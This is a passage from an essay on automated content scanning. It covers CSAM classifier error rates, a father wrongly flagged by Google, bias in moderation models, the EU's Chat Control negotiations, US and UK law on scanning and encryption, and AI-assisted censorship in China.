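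The best answer to these arguments predates the letters. In the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Claims by academic group calling for EU to abandon CSAM-blocking policies*, the charity's IT director replied to a similar letter from 2023. The director objected that the scientists had asked for an acceptable number of errors without saying what that number was. If they meant zero, the director argued, they were holding CSAM detection to a standard that nobody applies to speed cameras, airport scanners or sniffer dogs. These all make mistakes, and society has procedures to keep those mistakes from hurting innocent people. The director also recalled that critics had predicted disaster when companies began scanning with PhotoDNA, and wrote that "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized".

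The scientists should give their readers a figure. The charity was also right about PhotoDNA, as the arithmetic for hash matching shows, but we can infer little about classifiers from that record. The director also asked how the scientists could predict millions of errors a day on a single app if nobody had properly tested the tools. They couldn't know the number of errors, but their prediction is not outlandish. On an app that carries a billion pictures a day, a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would produce a million false alarms daily, while PhotoDNA's rate would produce one every 50 days.

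Human review is the most important procedure here, and it is more practical than the scientists imply. About 45 full-time reviewers, spending half a minute on each item, could check the 9.6 million false alarms in the Microsoft example in a year. But they would be strangers looking at 9.6 million private items, many of them presumably family photos, to find 23,400 real cases. A traveller whose belt buckle sets off an airport scanner is delayed a minute and can explain on the spot, whereas a parent whose bath-time photo is flagged never knows that a reviewer saw it and has no chance to explain.

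Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirmed only one innocent item in 1,000, they would still make 9,600 false reports a year, alongside the 23,400 correct ones.

Police figures suggest that many weak reports do reach the police, although the figures are hard to interpret. Breyer cites an "error rate" of 48 per cent from Germany's federal police for 2024. If that covers all 205,728 reports Germany received that year from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), nearly 99,000 of them failed whatever test the police applied. "Error" is Breyer's word, and the software was not necessarily wrong each time. Sweden told the Commission that some of the reports it receives describe nothing illegal under Swedish law, and that several reports can concern the same user. Denmark received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases. A report may also not lead to a case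 because the police can't identify anyone or have too few officers.

### The father in San Francisco

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen. A nurse asked the family to send photos before a video appointment, so he took some on his Android phone, which automatically copied them to Google's servers. The doctor prescribed antibiotics. Two days later Google disabled the father's account for "harmful content". Kashmir Hill told his story in The New York Times in August 2022, calling him only Mark.

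Mark lost his email, his contacts, the photos of his son's first years and, because Google was his mobile operator, his phone number. Google had reported him, and the San Francisco police obtained warrants for his internet searches, location history, messages and photos. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He had tried to reach Mark, but the phone number and email address no longer worked, so Mark learned about the investigation by post that December. Mark sent Google the police report, but Google still refused to restore his account. Hill found a second father, in Houston, who had also photographed his son for a doctor. The police cleared him too, but he didn't get his account back either.

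These pictures could not have been on any list of known images, so a classifier must have flagged them. It correctly detected a naked child's genitals, but nothing in the pictures showed that a nurse had asked for them. More training might not have helped, because an abuser could take the same picture. Google has people look at such material before it reports anyone, so human review, the safeguard the Canadian charity relies on, didn't prevent the false alarm either.

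Two fathers don't tell us how common such cases are. They do show that the damage from a false alarm depends less on the software than on what the company does next. If Google had frozen the photos and asked Mark about them, the same mistake would have cost him an embarrassing phone call. (Asking first has a price too, because a real abuser could use the warning to destroy evidence.)

### Who gets flagged and who gets missed

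Errors also affect some groups more than others. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's classifier caught 61.3 per cent of the CSAM images whose labels described the child as Black, against 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups. The classifier also did worse on the youngest children.

These errors are missed cases of abuse, not false alarms, so the immediate victims are children whom the scanner fails to protect. OpenAI could close the gap by lowering the threshold for flagging pictures of Black children, but that would subject Black families to more false alarms.

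Rodriguez and colleagues, one of whom works at ROOST, credit OpenAI for publishing the gap at all. Other makers of CSAM classifiers publish no such figures, so outsiders can't tell whether their tools are better or worse. An earlier Tech Policy Press article, *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, warned that without this information, safety teams set their thresholds wrongly and send human reviewers to the wrong places.

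For text, false alarms are the better-documented problem. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive as tweets by other people. Newer tools still have this problem. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), David Hartmann and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often treated the mere mention of a group, such as the word "black", as a sign of hate. They flagged too much harmless material about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people, including reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech. They also missed a lot of hate speech written in coded language.

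A model learns this bias because hateful posts in its training data often mention such groups. One remedy is to train it on counterexamples. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers*, which covers a model from 2024, describes sentences written with a gap for the subject. The sentence was hateful when the gap held a real group, such as "Latino", and harmless when it held an object, such as "black blanket". The model therefore had to learn that a colour word alone doesn't make a sentence hateful. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples to an earlier version's training data raised its score for detecting hate from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 means perfect precision and recall at every threshold. OpenAI claimed only that this reduced bias "to some degree".

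This kind of bias bears on the fourth condition, that monitoring is aimed at opinion. Nobody at these companies set out to silence people who answer racists, but a filter that wrongly flags their replies as racist insults still removes political opinions. People whose posts disappear may find it hard to believe that this was an accident, particularly if it keeps happening to people like them.

### Would a perfect scanner be less Orwellian?

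In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the Thought Police correctly suspect that Winston Smith hates the Party. A scanner that found dissidents without error would serve the Party better than the telescreen does, so a low error rate is no defence against the charge that monitoring is Orwellian. Nor would a high error rate stop a government that didn't mind arresting 410 innocent people to catch one opponent. False alarms might even help such a government, because even loyal people couldn't feel safe.

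Still, it matters that anyone can count these errors. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the poet Ampleforth thinks the police may have arrested him for leaving the word "God" in a Kipling poem because he needed a rhyme for "rod". No one can say whether his arrest was a mistake, because Oceania has no written rule that he could have kept or broken. Google's reviewers could say that 10 of 1,834 flagged items were not CSAM because the law defines CSAM and other people can check the definition. With a category such as "extremism" or "harmful content", an error rate measures only how closely the software matches the judgments of whoever labelled the examples, so even a scanner for "disloyalty" could have a very low one.

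Mark's case is closer to Kafka than to Orwell. Nobody at Google cared about his opinions. The company told him that he had done something seriously wrong, did not tell him exactly what, and treated the police's conclusion as irrelevant to its own. In *The Trial*, a painter tells Joseph K. that the judges he knows can't grant a final acquittal, only an apparent one, which leaves the charge open for another judge to take up at any time. Mark got something similar from the San Francisco police. A scanner with half as many false alarms would have made cases like his rarer but no easier to fix.

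## Scanning by company choice and scanning demanded by the state

No law required Google to scan Mark's photos. But once it found what looked like CSAM, American law required it to report him, and the San Francisco police then investigated. So the third condition of the Orwellian charge, state power, fits the report and the investigation better than it fits Google's decision to scan.

Governments can have more or less influence over a company's decision to scan. Scanning is *chosen* when a company does it for its own reasons, such as keeping advertisers or avoiding a scandal, and no law forbids it. It is *permitted* when it is legal only because lawmakers have made an exception. It is *pressed* when officials reward companies that scan or threaten those that don't, and *ordered* when the law requires it. The European Union has practised or debated all four since 2020.

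### How scanning became an exception in Europe

The EU's ePrivacy directive of 2002 guarantees the confidentiality of communications. For years it covered phone companies but not webmail or chat apps, so their providers could choose to scan private messages. On 21 December 2020 a new telecoms code brought those services under the directive. Facebook stopped scanning its European users' messages, while Google and Microsoft carried on. NCMEC said the reports it received about the EU fell by 58 per cent over the next 18 weeks.

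In July 2021 the EU passed a temporary exception, or "derogation", which lifted the confidentiality rules for companies that chose to look for child sexual abuse but did not oblige any company to do so. In May 2022 the Commission proposed a permanent law, the original "Chat Control". Under it, authorities could have issued "detection orders" requiring a service to search for grooming and for known and new child sexual abuse material, even in encrypted messages. The EU's own data protection authorities warned that the proposal could be disproportionate.

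The European Parliament answered in November 2023 that scanning orders should be a last resort, aimed at specific targets and approved by a judge. The Council of the EU, where the member governments sit, took two years longer to agree on a position. Agence Europe's *Child sexual abuse material* reported that Denmark put compulsory scanning back into the draft when it took over the Council's presidency in July 2025. The governments dropped compulsory scanning that November and proposed instead to make the temporary exception permanent.

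Some critics thought this only made the compulsion less visible. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, quotes the writer Ken Macon, who argued that the text rewards or penalises services according to whether they agree to "voluntary" scanning. His claim is overstated but partly right. The Council's text would have national authorities sort services by risk and would let them require the riskier ones to reduce it. A company might decide that scanning was the easiest way to satisfy its regulator, and its choice would then closely resemble scanning under pressure.

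### The gap, and the law that came back

The temporary exception was due to end on 3 April 2026. The Commission wanted to extend it by two years. The Parliament offered an extension to August 2027, but with tighter limits. The European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* says these limits would have let companies look for grooming or new CSAM only after someone had made a concrete report. Talks with the Council failed, and on 26 March the Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions. Daily Sabah's *EU lawmakers reject extension of child abuse detection rules* reported that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called this "a serious setback for the protection of our children".

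The EU exception that gave companies a legal basis to scan for child sexual abuse online lapsed. Child Helpline International's *Joint Statement on the End of EU Legal Basis to Detect CSA* (2026) said that Europe was "switching its detection of child sexual abuse online off" and cited a letter signed by more than 245 organisations. But Google, Microsoft, Meta and Snapchat said they would go on scanning, and complained that they no longer had legal certainty. According to The Star's *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse*, the Commission declined to say whether the companies were breaking the law. Its spokesman said that protecting children "should not be subject to autonomous business decisions by companies".

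Meta responded to the same legal gap in opposite ways, stopping its scanning in 2020 and continuing it in 2026. That makes the spokesman's complaint hard to dismiss, because under a voluntary system a few executives decide how much abuse anyone finds. In the spring of 2026, at least four companies were willing to scan when it might have been illegal, which suggests that companies don't scan only because governments want them to.

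The exception returned even though more members of the Parliament voted to reject it than to keep it. In July the Council sent its version to the Parliament for a second reading, at which members can reject or amend a text only with an absolute majority of the whole chamber. On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject it, 276 voted against rejecting it and 17 abstained. *EU Parliament revives child-abuse scanning bill* (Stan, 2026) puts the threshold at 361 votes, so the text survived. (The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026) gives 360; 361 is the figure when all 720 seats are filled.) An amendment to exclude encrypted messages won the required majority. The Council accepted it on 23 July, and the text became Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, in force until 3 April 2028.

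The regulation attaches conditions to its permission. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026) sets them out:

- Companies may not scan audio.
- They must use the least intrusive technology available and tell users clearly that they rely on the exception.
- A person must confirm any suspected new CSAM or grooming before the company reports it.
- The company must then report every verified suspicion without delay.

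Even in this voluntary system, then, a company may choose whether to look but not whether to tell.

The encryption clause excludes any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" also rule out client-side scanning of messages the phone has not yet encrypted. France told the other governments that it had "serious concern" about this very broad wording and agreed to it only to avoid delaying the law, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). The Council also noted that accepting the clause did not settle its position on the permanent law, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026).

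### What each side wants from the permanent law

Negotiators hope to finish that law on 8 December 2026. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, reports for the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org that the governments want companies to be free to choose to scan everyone's messages, while the Parliament wants authorities to be able to compel the scanning of suspects. The Parliament's plan is more Orwellian if judged by state power alone, but far less so if judged by coverage, because it would leave almost everybody's messages alone.

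The Council and the Commission both want to make voluntary scanning permanent, but governments disagree about how much it should cover. According to a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November, summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), at least nine countries want companies to be able to look for known CSAM, new CSAM and grooming. Others would leave out grooming, and some would allow only known material. France and Hungary called grooming a red line. The Commission's representative said that legal uncertainty stops some providers from searching at scale. Spain's representative said that Spanish groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok, though this better supports scanning public posts than private messages.

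Child-protection groups have a stronger reason for wanting the full scope. Hash matching finds only known images, so it would miss a new photograph of abuse that a classifier might catch. Grooming detection could in principle stop the abuse before any picture is taken. A coalition quoted by the children's-rights network Eurochild asked for a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that compiles lists of known images, stressed that matching them is effective, preserves privacy and is already in use. Given how many false alarms each method would produce, the charity's case for matching known images is much stronger than the coalition's case for detecting everything else.

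The Parliament's negotiators want to allow searches only for known material, only of specific users, and only with a judge's approval. Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) reports that Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, told netzpolitik.org that any text allowing mass surveillance would be unlawful and would fail in court. Her view has some legal support. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted automated analysis of everyone's traffic data only for limited periods, during a serious threat to national security. The preamble to the 2026 regulation also acknowledges that permanent, indiscriminate monitoring of all users' communications interferes with the right to confidentiality. Such interference can still be lawful if it is necessary and proportionate, but making the exception permanent removes one of the better arguments for it, that it is temporary.

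Opponents of the Parliament's plan can reply that the police need some way of learning whom to suspect. The European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group that backs scanning, says in *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting* that up to 99 per cent of CSAM reports have come from the platforms' voluntary searches. If so, a system that searched only known suspects would have far fewer to search. Reports from users, hotlines and undercover officers would have to fill the gap, and nobody has shown that they could.

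*EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reports that a sixth round of talks ended without agreement on private chats. The Irish presidency of the Council then considered bypassing the Parliament's negotiators and approaching the leaders of their political groups, although it denies having contacted them. The three institutions had provisionally agreed in the spring to exclude encrypted messages. But *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a leaked Irish proposal to remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association (DAV) warned that this could open the way to client-side scanning.

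The association's president, Stefan von Raumer, also argues that voluntary participation by providers does not make suspicionless mass surveillance compatible with the rule of law. He says a search of private messages should require concrete suspicion and a judge's order, and that lawyers' correspondence should stay confidential. The latest proposal would combine permanent voluntary scanning with broader detection orders. Konstantin Macher of the German group Digitale Gesellschaft called this ridiculous, arguing that offering both is no compromise when the choice is between mass surveillance and targeted measures.

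Von Raumer is right that people whose messages a company scans did not volunteer. But a company's ability to refuse gives the public some protection against the state. A government that wanted a voluntary scanner to look for political slogans would have to persuade the company to add them. Under an order, the company could not refuse unless a court stepped in. If the talks fail on 8 December, the temporary regulation stays in force until April 2028.

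### What scanning finds

NCMEC's reports about the EU, which the European Commission broke down by type of service, give some idea of how much scanning produces.

| Source of NCMEC reports about the EU (thousands) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, messaging or email | 1,015 | 832 | 344 |
| Social media or gaming | 326 | 352 | 394 |
| Other | 162 | 160 | 213 |
| Total | 1,503 | 1,344 | 951 |

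Reports from messaging services fell by 59 per cent in 2024, while the law permitting them to scan stayed the same. NCMEC attributes part of the decline in reports to services that moved to end-to-end encryption and stopped scanning. Meta, which accounts for most of the material that companies find in the EU, began encrypting Messenger chats by default in December 2023. That product decision, made in California, probably had a larger effect on how much material scanning found in Europe than anything the EU's lawmakers did in those years.

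Reports of grooming, by contrast, rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024. Part of that rise may be due to a change in reporting rules, because in 2024 the United States began requiring companies to report the online enticement of children.

Politicians do not always use these figures carefully. The EPP Group said that the lapse of the exception caused Europe to miss as many as 55,000 reports a day. The group appears to have used NCMEC's worldwide total for 2024, which was 19.85 million reports, or about 54,000 a day. Only about 2,600 a day concerned the EU, and about 940 of those came from the kind of service that the exception covers. The group also said that the law barred companies from flagging this material, although several had announced that they would continue to do so.

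It is much harder to say how many children scanning helps. Member states told the Commission they had identified 22,473 child victims in 2024. Germany reported 19,344 of them, but its statistics include cases unrelated to the internet. The other countries reported 3,129 in total, and some of their figures are doubtful too. Cyprus, for instance, counted the victims in all its investigations of child sexual exploitation.

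Austria counted only children it identified from NCMEC reports. In 2024, it received 18,276 reports and identified six children. Denmark identified 105 from 10,918 reports, about thirty times as many per report. Both countries received their reports from NCMEC, so better software is unlikely to explain the difference. The Danish police may have had more time for the reports, or the two countries may have counted differently.

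Conviction figures are even less informative. Only Estonia and Sweden confirmed that their figures covered convictions resulting from NCMEC reports alone. In 2024, Estonia had 4 such convictions and Sweden had 14. Sweden had reported 95 the year before, so its low 2024 figure may partly reflect how long cases take.

These low ratios do not show that scanning fails. The six children in Austria matter, and removing a picture may also help someone whom the police rescued years ago. She has an interest in stopping strangers from sharing it, and a count of newly identified victims leaves her out. However, LinkedIn scanned more than 24 million images and videos from the EU in 2024 and found one piece of CSAM. Hash matching reveals little about the other 24 million, but a law that allowed more intrusive methods would be hard to defend if they found as little.

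The Commission had to report on whether the exception was proportionate, meaning whether its benefits justified the intrusion. It found the available data "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" but said there were "no indications that the derogation is not proportionate". The second statement does little to support the exception, because the data were too poor to settle the question either way. The companies had not told the Commission whether they used the least intrusive methods or had assessed the risks to privacy, as the law required.

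The Commission also thought it wrong to set a minimum number of rescued children, given the harm abuse does to each child. That is understandable, but it leaves unclear what result would count as evidence against the law.

### Why American law depends on companies volunteering

The United States has gone furthest in separating the duty to report from the duty to search. Under section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, a company that learns of apparent CSAM on its service must report it to NCMEC, and a large company that knowingly fails to do so can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence. The section expressly does not require companies to monitor their users or search for such material. NCMEC, which is based in Virginia, passes the reports on to police in the United States and abroad, so the Austrian police can receive a report from it about a message between two people in Vienna.

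Congress had a constitutional reason for leaving searches to companies. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires a warrant, but it binds only the government and those acting for it. If a private person searches someone's belongings and takes what she finds to the police, the police may use it. The Supreme Court set the limits of this "private search" doctrine in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), in which FedEx employees opened a damaged parcel and found white powder. Federal agents could look without a warrant at what the employees had already seen, because they learned nothing new by doing so, but any further search still had to be reasonable under the Fourth Amendment.

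Two appeals courts have applied this to scanned email. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four pictures attached to a man's email with a known image. AOL sent the message unopened to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four. Judge Neil Gorsuch, now on the Supreme Court, held that NCMEC counts as a government body because Congress gives it police duties and lets it possess images that are illegal for others to possess. It had learned more than AOL knew by opening the email and the other three pictures, so it had conducted its own search. Ackerman still lost because the courts found that the investigators had acted in good faith.

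In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), an appeals court threw out Luke Wilson's federal conviction because an officer in San Diego had opened, without a warrant, four pictures Wilson attached to his emails. Google's software had matched all four, but no Google employee had looked at them before the officer did. The court reasoned that the officer learned what the pictures showed, while Google's report had given only a general label. Other appeals courts disagree. The Sixth Circuit held in 2020 that a hash match makes it virtually certain what a file contains, so an officer who opens it learns nothing that matters.

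Police can comply with *Wilson* by getting a warrant, which is easy enough when they have a hash match. But they don't need one if a company employee has already looked at the picture. Although the rule is meant to protect privacy, it gives companies a reason to have more strangers look at private photos.

All this depends on the company having searched for its own reasons. If Congress tried to catch more abusers by ordering every email service to scan, a defendant could argue that the service was acting for the state and that the state had searched his mail without a warrant or any suspicion of him. Judges might then exclude the pictures from his trial, so the law could make abusers harder to convict.

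The risk could arise from government pressure well short of an outright order. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that allowed, but did not require, railways to test workers for drugs after certain incidents. The Court still treated the tests as government searches, because the government had removed the legal obstacles, made clear that it wanted the tests and claimed a right to the results. A duty to report CSAM does not go that far, and appeals courts have repeatedly found that companies scanning for it act privately. But the reasoning in *Skinner* would threaten scanning that companies do under government pressure. Opponents used this argument against the EARN IT Act, which would have exposed companies to more lawsuits over CSAM. Congress considered versions of the bill in 2020, 2022 and 2023 and passed none.

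Defenders of compulsory scanning have two replies. The first is that the government can sometimes search without suspicion, since the court in *Skinner* upheld the drug tests on grounds of railway safety. This is the weaker reply, because the court has since rejected such searches when their main purpose is to catch criminals, as with roadblocks for drugs. The second is that courts may admit evidence that police gathered while relying honestly on a law that judges later struck down. This would protect only convictions that rest on searches made before the courts ruled.

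American and European lawyers therefore have opposite concerns. American courts focus on who conducted the search, so they are less likely to exclude evidence if a company chose freely to scan. EU law focuses on the effect on users, and the 2026 regulation describes even voluntary scanning as an interference with everyone's privacy. Von Raumer's objection, which seems obvious in Germany, would do little to help a defendant in an American criminal court.

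### Pressure to remove lawful posts

Child abuse is a crime everywhere the companies operate, so a government that asks them to find it is asking them to look for something illegal. But officials also ask platforms to remove opinions that people have a right to express. Because platforms already have the scanners and staff to do this, an informal request from an influential office can easily take the place of a censorship law.

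In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users alleged that the Biden administration had pushed platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. White House staff had sent Facebook angry emails about vaccine posts, and officials had publicly discussed changing the law that shields platforms from lawsuits. In July 2023, District Judge Terry Doughty wrote that the government seemed to have taken on a role like "an Orwellian 'Ministry of Truth'" and restricted its contacts with the companies.

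The Supreme Court reversed this in June 2024, by six votes to three, without deciding whether the officials had broken the law. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue because they couldn't show that the government, rather than the platforms, was responsible for the restrictions on them. The platforms had their own policies on false health claims and had begun enforcing them before much of the pressure from officials. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, called the officials' conduct "blatantly unconstitutional".

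The ruling exposes a weakness in any test based on who decided to remove a post. When a company and a government both want a post gone, its author usually cannot prove whose decision led to the removal. It can be true both that the platform applied its own rules and that an official only asked.

A month earlier, the court had ruled unanimously in a clearer case, *NRA v. Vullo*. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressured insurers to stop doing business with it. According to the complaint, she told executives at Lloyd's that she would be more lenient about unrelated violations if they cooperated. The justices held that officials may criticise a view and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not use threats against a third party to punish or suppress it. But an appeals court ruled in July 2025 that Vullo was immune from the lawsuit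 because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump signed an order forbidding federal officials to take part in unconstitutional censorship. That October, Attorney General Pam Bondi said the Justice Department had demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, and that Apple had done so. Facebook took down a Chicago group with a similar purpose after the department contacted it. Bondi said such tools endangered officers. ICEBlock's developer replied that he was exercising free speech, and sued in December 2025.

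Officials of both parties have pressed companies to remove material that its creators considered lawful speech. These cases involve much less monitoring than scanning every email for CSAM, but they are closer to what Orwell described because officials with power over a company objected to what people were saying.

### Orders to encrypted services

Britain has already given its communications regulator, Ofcom, the power that the EU's governments abandoned. Under section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can require a company to use "accredited technology" to find CSAM in private messages as well as public posts, or to make its best efforts to develop such technology. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. The act makes no exception for end-to-end encryption. Before it passed, Signal and WhatsApp both said they would leave the country rather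 than weaken their encryption.

Under the act, Ofcom can order scanning only if it has obtained an expert's report and considers the order necessary and proportionate. The technology must also meet accuracy standards that the government approves. In September 2023 a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom would issue an order only where scanning was technically feasible. Campaigners took this as a retreat, but the power stayed in the act. Ofcom had not yet used it when it consulted on the accuracy standards in December 2024.

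Early in 2025 the British government also reportedly used a different law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, to demand access to files that Apple's customers had encrypted in iCloud. That February, Apple withdrew the optional encryption from British users in response. A government that threatens a company over encryption may therefore get readable files on the company's servers without anyone building a scanner.

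The European Court of Human Rights considered a state demand for decryption in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). In 2017 Russia's security service, the FSB, told the messaging company Telegram to help it decrypt the messages of six people it suspected of terrorism. The six had used Telegram's end-to-end encrypted "secret chats". Telegram refused, saying it could not open those chats without weakening the encryption for everybody. A Russian court fined the company, and another ordered the app blocked. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user who was not one of the six, complained that the demand threatened his privacy too.

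The court agreed with him. It found that Russian law made companies store everyone's messages for up to six months and gave the security services access without adequate safeguards. It also held that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate, because it risked weakening protection for all users to reach a few. The judges mentioned other methods police could use against suspects, such as searching their devices.

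Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022 and could ignore the judgment. Britain and all the EU's member states still belong to the convention, and the EU's charter must protect the rights it shares with the convention at least as strongly. A British user of WhatsApp could rely on *Podchasov* if Ofcom ordered the company to break its encryption.

Client-side scanning would be a harder case, because Ofcom could argue that a scanner on the phone leaves the encryption intact. The user could answer that the scanner would still change every customer's phone to catch a small number of abusers, and that the court objected to the FSB's demand for the same reason. The user's argument seems stronger, although a British judge would surely notice that the FSB had no accuracy standards and was not looking for CSAM.

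## Government monitoring of political speech

The fourth condition of the Orwellian charge, the one closest to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, covers governments that take an interest in people's politics. A government that scans for crimes such as child abuse and terrorism can at least say it has no such interest.

### Telling opinions from crimes

Many crimes are committed with words, such as emailing a mayor a threat to shoot her or defrauding pensioners by writing to them in the name of their bank. Police looking for such messages have to read what people write, but they are not concerned with the sender's views on the mayor's housing policy. Monitoring aims at opinion if people can get into trouble just for holding a view on public affairs or discussing it with others.

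A rough test of whether software is monitoring political opinion is to reverse the view in a message, change nothing else, and see whether the result changes. Software that detects threats will flag an email threatening a mayor whether its author thinks the mayor is too left-wing or too right-wing. The software is screening for opinion if it flags "the mayor must resign" but ignores "the mayor must stay."

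Praise for violence is harder to classify. Someone who celebrates a massacre is expressing an opinion, but officials may reasonably worry that he will help with the next one. If they pursue people who celebrate one side's massacres and ignore those who celebrate the other's, they are policing politics. Disinformation is even harder to classify. A false claim about the date of an election isn't an opinion, but someone in the government has to decide which claims are false, and political arguments are full of claims that nobody can settle.

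### China's deputised platforms

The Chinese government leaves most censorship to the companies that carry the speech. Under the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, a company that discovers banned information must stop it spreading, keep a record and report it to the authorities. The banned categories include content that "harms the national image" or "disrupts social order". Regulators can fine a company that fails to do this, or shut down its service. Users have to register under their real identities, so the authorities can trace a post to the person who wrote it.

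Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) describe the result in *The party's AI* as a market in which the Communist Party sets the limits of speech and companies compete to sell the means of enforcing them. They wrote the report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, with funding from the Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments. Much of their evidence comes from procurement notices, job advertisements and companies' descriptions of their own products. These show what Chinese firms sell and what officials want to buy, but not how well the products work.

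Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, says its moderation system gives users risk scores and punishes repeat offenders more heavily. A workplace version checks nicknames, group chats and announcements. The search company Baidu sells a tool that clients can run on their own servers, and says it has cooperated with the police in more than 100 criminal cases. Those tools focus on fraud and cybercrime, but political posts could reach the police in the same way.

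Nobody gives these companies a complete list of what to delete, and the limits change with the news. A company that is unsure of the limits has a strong incentive to delete too much.

### What Citizen Lab found on WeChat

WeChat filters messages on Tencent's servers, so outsiders can't extract the list of banned words from the app. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, tests the filter by sending messages and checking which ones arrive. Its researchers set up group chats in which one account had a mainland Chinese phone number and the others had Canadian numbers. They pasted in text from news articles, and if the Chinese account didn't receive a message, they shortened the text until they found the words that triggered the filter.

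WeChat's filter often blocks a message only when it contains a particular combination of words, each harmless alone. Between 1 January and 15 February 2020, the researchers found 516 blocked combinations related to the new coronavirus. Some criticised China's leaders, while others referred neutrally to official policy or to Li Wenliang, the doctor whom police had reprimanded for warning colleagues. WeChat did not tell the sender or the recipient when it blocked a message.

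Citizen Lab then showed that WeChat also analyses files sent by people outside China. The researchers created politically sensitive documents that nobody had sent before, so each had a new MD5 fingerprint. They sent these files between two foreign accounts, and the files arrived normally. When they later sent the same files to a Chinese account, WeChat blocked them at once. Files sent between users outside China therefore help Tencent censor people in China, even though the foreign users see no censorship themselves.

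The filter covers private jokes too. The exiled Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026) gives an example in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In September 2025, a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. One WeChat user reported that a joke he sent a colleague about Xi and "immortality" stayed on his computer but disappeared from his phone, and that the colleague never got it.

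On Weibo, a public platform resembling X, a post may appear before a censor removes it. Researchers led by Tao Zhu found in 2013 that nearly 90 per cent of the deletions they recorded happened within a day of posting. Weibo also restricts what people can search for. In 2023 Citizen Lab compared search on eight services in China, including Weibo, and found more than 60,000 censorship rules. Some rules block all results, while others allow only results from approved sources, so the person searching may not notice that anything is missing.

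### Language models as censors

Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI now does much of China's online censorship, but that companies still need people to judge satire and coded speech. They examined more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers from 2025. Employers asked for "political acumen" and most often offered 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). Reviewers also had to report the software's mistakes so that engineers could improve it.

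TechCrunch reported in March 2025 that a researcher had found an unsecured database of 133,000 pieces of Chinese text, with instructions telling a language model to pick out sensitive material about politics, social life and the military. One text was a businessman's complaint about local police shaking down entrepreneurs. Nobody has established who built the system or whether it ever ran on a live platform, so the database is better evidence of what its builders intended than of actual monitoring.

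Officials also want to know what people are thinking before they protest. "Public opinion" systems track topics across platforms, measure whether the mood is turning hostile and warn the authorities. Most commercial models handle Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean badly, because few people in China speak these languages and companies would earn little from improving the models. The state is therefore paying a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing to develop models in all four. On its website, the laboratory gives its goal as a "public-opinion prevention and control platform", which it says will stop false information from undermining ethnic unity. Again, Ryan and colleagues found evidence only of a stated plan and its funding.

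American models have played a small part. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) reports that OpenAI banned a group of accounts in February 2025 after tracing them to China. Their operators had used ChatGPT to debug a tool that searched social media for human rights demonstrations and reported them to the Chinese authorities.

Law sees a weakness in this monitoring, which scholars call the "authoritarian data problem". Classifiers learn from examples, but frightened people don't write down their dissent, or they write it in code. More effective censorship therefore leaves fewer examples for training the next classifier. Posts from X or Facebook are a poor substitute, because people who can speak freely don't need the puns and homophones that Chinese users invent.

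The shortage of examples is less of a problem for a language model that works from a written rule. But no rule covers a form of protest that nobody has thought of yet. In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against COVID lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper, which had no words for a filter to detect. Once censors understood, they could add blank sheets to the instructions. Law finds such inventions encouraging. I expect language models to shorten the time each new one works, but not to stop people from inventing more.

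### Fear, friction and flooding

The political scientist Margaret Roberts argues in *Censored* (2018) that China relies less on fear to keep people in line, as readers of Orwell would expect, than on friction and flooding. Friction makes information slow or awkward to reach. For example, a search returns nothing, or a foreign website opens only with a virtual private network (VPN), software that gets around the country's blocks. Flooding buries unwelcome news under other material.

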